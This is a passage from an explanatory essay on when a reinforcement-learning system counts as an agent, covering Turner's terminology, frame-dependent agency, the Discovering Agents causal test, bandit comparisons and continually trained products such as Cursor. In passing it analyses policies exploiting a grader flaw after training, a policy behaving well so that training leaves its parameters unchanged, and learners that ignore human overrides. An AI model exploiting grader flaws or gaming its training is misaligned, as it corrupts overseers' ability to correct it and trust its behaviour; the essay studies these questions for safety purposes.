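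The term "RL-trained agent" still calls the trained network an agent, which Turner objects to in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*. Turner compares this to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". Researchers need to find out whether a trained network plans or pursues goals, and the term "policy" leaves that question open. Turner is willing to call a policy's computation agentic once there is evidence that it plans towards a goal represented inside it.

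Turner also argues that no evidence supports calling a trained policy an "agent". Researchers were already using the term by 1995, long before anyone could study what deep networks learn. Turner asks readers to imagine training the same 48-layer transformer either by reinforcement learning or to predict text. Many would say that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce internal planning, but partly because the field calls the policies it trains agents. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning does make a pretrained model combine its abilities to pursue goals, but regards this as an uncertain empirical claim.

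Turner would also replace "reward" with "reinforcement", since "reward" suggests something pleasant that the policy will seek. A commenter who tried this had trouble naming negative rewards, because in behavioural psychology "negative reinforcement" means removing something unpleasant, which is good for the animal. Psychologists call a bad outcome "punishment", but that word has the same drawback as "reward".

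Another commenter preferred to keep "agent" and correct its misleading associations, because changing a widely used term takes a lot of effort. Turner replied that nobody needs to coordinate, since any writer can switch to "policy" independently and readers will understand. That seems right for a single trained network, but if the system also includes a planner, a memory or continuing updates, "policy" may suggest something simpler than what is running.

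A later review of Turner's essay argues that the whole training algorithm is more plausibly an agent than the policy is. The review defines an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. The training algorithm fits this definition because it learns about the environment, produces a policy as its plan, and carries out the plan when the policy runs. The case is stronger if learning continues while the policy is in use than if training ends first. The policy alone would qualify only if it could do reinforcement learning in its own context, which the reviewer considered far from obvious. Bandit policies that learn with frozen parameters do a simple version of this, and some language models do it unreliably.

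### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no choice of agent is correct in itself. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

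An engineer can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in more than one place. Abel and colleagues cite an example from Nan Jiang, in which a neural network processes the images that a learning algorithm receives. The engineer can count every layer as part of the agent, or only the last few. If only the last few count, the agent observes the output of the early layers instead of the image. Jiang proved that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary goes.

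Identifying a system's goal is harder, because every behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to set 20 degrees. Every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere. To distinguish meaningful goals from trivial ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help predict behaviour.

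Whether a policy that maps each state to an action can adapt depends on the definition of adaptation. If any change in output counts, the policy adapts whenever a new state leads to a different action. If adaptation means responding differently to the same state, the policy never adapts.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for engineering purposes. Suppose an engineer wants to predict what a deployed system will do if its grader breaks next month. The engineer has a good reason to reject a frame that leaves out the system's weekly updates, because it may lead to a wrong prediction.

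The time span is important when deciding which system counts as the agent. In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) builds a mainly biological theory around timescales and rejects the idea that agency is all or nothing. In reinforcement learning, a system that fails to adapt within an episode may adapt completely over a week.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This can be tested by changing the effects of the system's actions and checking whether its policy changes. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would pick a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an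 agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ice means it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

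Each ordinary variable has a matching *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes:

- The mouse's choice has its decision rule as a mechanism.
- The mouse's position has the slipperiness of the ice, here the 0.75.
- Getting the cheese has the cheese's usual location, here the 0.9.

If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3 and choosing left with 0.7. A mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. The mechanism for the cheese has therefore affected the mechanism for the choice. The same happens if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

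The full procedure for finding agents is as follows:

1. List the variables and their mechanisms, and specify how to measure and set each one.
2. For each pair, hold everything else fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, stop the first one's ordinary variable from affecting anything downstream, and check whether the response remains.
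4. Then stop the responding variable from affecting anything downstream, and check whether the response disappears.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other one a utility, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the arrow from the cheese passes the test. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so step 3 leaves the mouse's response intact. The response disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up.

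The arrow from the ice fails at step 3. If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still detect an agent, but it may also label non-agents as agents.

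### Changes before and after training

The mouse responds to the change only if it can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen, to which the policy can adapt, from changes made afterwards. In the mouse's case, the first kind applies to every trial while the mouse is learning, and the second applies to a single trial after it has finished.

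In the two-room problem, reversing the signs of the rewards before training changes the resulting policy, but reversing them after an engineer has frozen the policy does not. The arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy therefore appears only in the first experiment.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. By their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

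### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Even with the timing settled, the number of agents depends on which variables the engineer lists. Kenton and colleagues show this with a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose an action. If the list includes the critic's predictions, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for its action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction.

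For example, suppose the critic predicts 2 for left and 1 for right, so the actor picks left. The environment then changes so that going right earns 3. The actor keeps going left until the critic raises its prediction for right above 2. If the engineer leaves the critic out of the list, the same system looks like a single agent that responds to the actual reward.

Both descriptions are accurate, but it is misleading to model only the critic as an agent and treat the actor as part of the machinery. Standard analysis of the diagram then implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward, even though the actor and critic together clearly do influence it.

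A recurrent policy raises the same difficulty over time. The stay-or-switch policy is one unchanging function from its history to its next pull, so an engineer who treats that whole function as the decision rule finds no adaptation when the arms swap. An engineer who treats each pull as a separate round and measures how often the policy pulls the left arm does find adaptation, because from the second pull on, the policy pulls left 90% of the time if the left arm is the good one and 10% of the time if the right arm is.

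In this second frame, the procedure labels the displayed reward as the policy's utility. If the display no longer depends on the payout, the policy stops responding to which arm pays, so the payout is only a means to the displayed reward. If the engineer inverts the display, left pulls fall from 90% to 10%. If the arms no longer affect the payout, the policy pulls left half the time on average whatever the display shows, because its first pull is random.

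But this policy is only the rule "stay after a 1, switch after a 0". A utility in Kenton and colleagues' sense is therefore something behaviour adapts towards, and the policy needn't represent it as a goal or plan for it. The test can't replace evidence about the policy's internal computation.

### Objections to the causal test

Including the creation process may make the test count too many systems as agents. Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap doesn't pursue anything, but if bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps. Under the test, the cap and its manufacturers together are therefore an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The result is harmless if the engineer remembers which part adapts, here the manufacturer.

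Frozen language models are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in words, that the consequences of an action have changed. A frozen language model can also read about such a change, such as a change to its grader, and adapt while its parameters stay the same. Kenton and colleagues qualify their claim about frozen policies with "in general", which allows for this exception.

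Only some planning systems can respond to a change in reward without further training. Suppose a new rule makes stalemate a win for the side that forces it, and engineers edit the simulator that AlphaZero's search uses. With its parameters frozen, AlphaZero would start playing for stalemates that its search can reach, although its evaluation of distant positions would still reflect the old rule. MuZero's search uses learned predictions instead of a simulator, so the change could not affect how a frozen MuZero plays.

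A negative result can also come from a poor experiment. The change has to alter the best policy, and the system has to be able to find out about the change. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to change language models' beliefs about a grader.

The assumption of optimal responses does not always hold for real algorithms. For a policy whose actions a human can override, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the override to the policy, because a policy that ignored the override would generally get less reward. But Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning, under suitable conditions, converges to the same policy as if there were no overrides. A system trained that way would lack the arrow, since it would adapt to changes in its reward but not to changes in when people intervene.

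Kenton and colleagues also describe two cases in which the procedure fails. It merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share exactly the same utility, and it misses an agent whose actions affect its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves. The second failure matters for trained policies because a policy that behaved well so that the training procedure would not change its parameters would exert influence in roughly this way.

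### Three systems after the same change

We can compare three kinds of system directly using a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. After the initial training, an engineer swaps the arms.

The first system is a frozen policy without a reward input. Its engineers trained it with the good arm always on the left, so it pulls left every time. The second is the frozen stay-or-switch policy, which receives its last reward as input. The third is a softmax policy that, like the first, has no reward input. It starts by pulling left 99% of the time, but its training procedure keeps running, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5.

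| | Frozen policy, no reward input | Recurrent policy with reward input | System whose weights keep updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adapts | Nothing | Contents of memory | Parameters |
| Information it adapts to | None | Displayed reward | Reward used in updates |
| Time needed | Never adapts | One pull | About 700 pulls to reach even odds |
| Average reward on the first pull after the swap | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
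| Average reward later | 0.10 | 0.82 | Close to 0.9 |
| Result of falsifying only the display | No change | Follows the false display | No change |
| Result of falsifying only the reward used in updates | No change | No change | Follows the false reward |
| Agent by the causal test? | Only together with its original training | Yes, if each pull is a separate round | Yes, over many pulls |

The third system is slow because it rarely pulls the right-hand arm. On average, the gap between its two preferences shrinks by 0.16π(1 − π) per pull, where π is the probability of pulling the left-hand arm. When π is 99%, the gap shrinks by about 0.0016 per pull. A policy that started at 90% would reach even odds after about 85 pulls.

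These systems should respond differently to a grader flaw that appears only after training. The frozen policy will exploit the flaw only as often as its existing behavior happens to trigger it. The recurrent policy may discover the flaw and exploit it for as long as its memory lasts, if its input includes the extra reward. The updating system can come to exploit the flaw more and more without ever observing the reward, and it will keep doing so after its working memory is cleared.

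An engineer can also use the predictions to decide where to intervene. Correcting the display helps with the recurrent policy but has no effect on the updating system, where the engineer has to correct the reward used in the update. For the frozen policy, neither correction has any effect until someone trains it again.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Some deployed products combine these types. The company that makes the code editor Cursor reported in September 2025 that it trains its autocomplete model on whether users accept suggestions, and releases new versions several times a day. In the company's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability a, the average reward for showing it is a − 0.25, so training favours showing suggestions that users accept more than a quarter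 of the time.

Suppose users lose patience with one kind of suggestion, and its acceptance rate falls from 30% to 20%. The version in use has frozen parameters, so it keeps showing these suggestions, at an average reward of −0.05. Later versions, trained on the new rejections, should show them less. The product therefore behaves like the frozen policy in the table over a minute and like the updating system over several days. Its suggestions may also change users' habits, and this kind of effect can carry over between episodes.

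Other products learn through memory. A chatbot that saves notes about a user can change its answers in the next conversation while its parameters stay the same. If the notes record which answers the user praised, the chatbot keeps some information about the user's approval until someone deletes the notes. The company may separately train a later version on users' ratings, as OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT's browsing feature allowed. That update changes the product for all users.

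How we describe the agent therefore affects how long a test result remains valid. Suppose users often accept code suggestions that look right but contain a security hole. A safety test can measure how often the current version makes such suggestions, and that rate should hold while the parameters and the users' requests stay the same. But each acceptance earns a reward of 0.75 in the next update, so later versions may make such suggestions more often.
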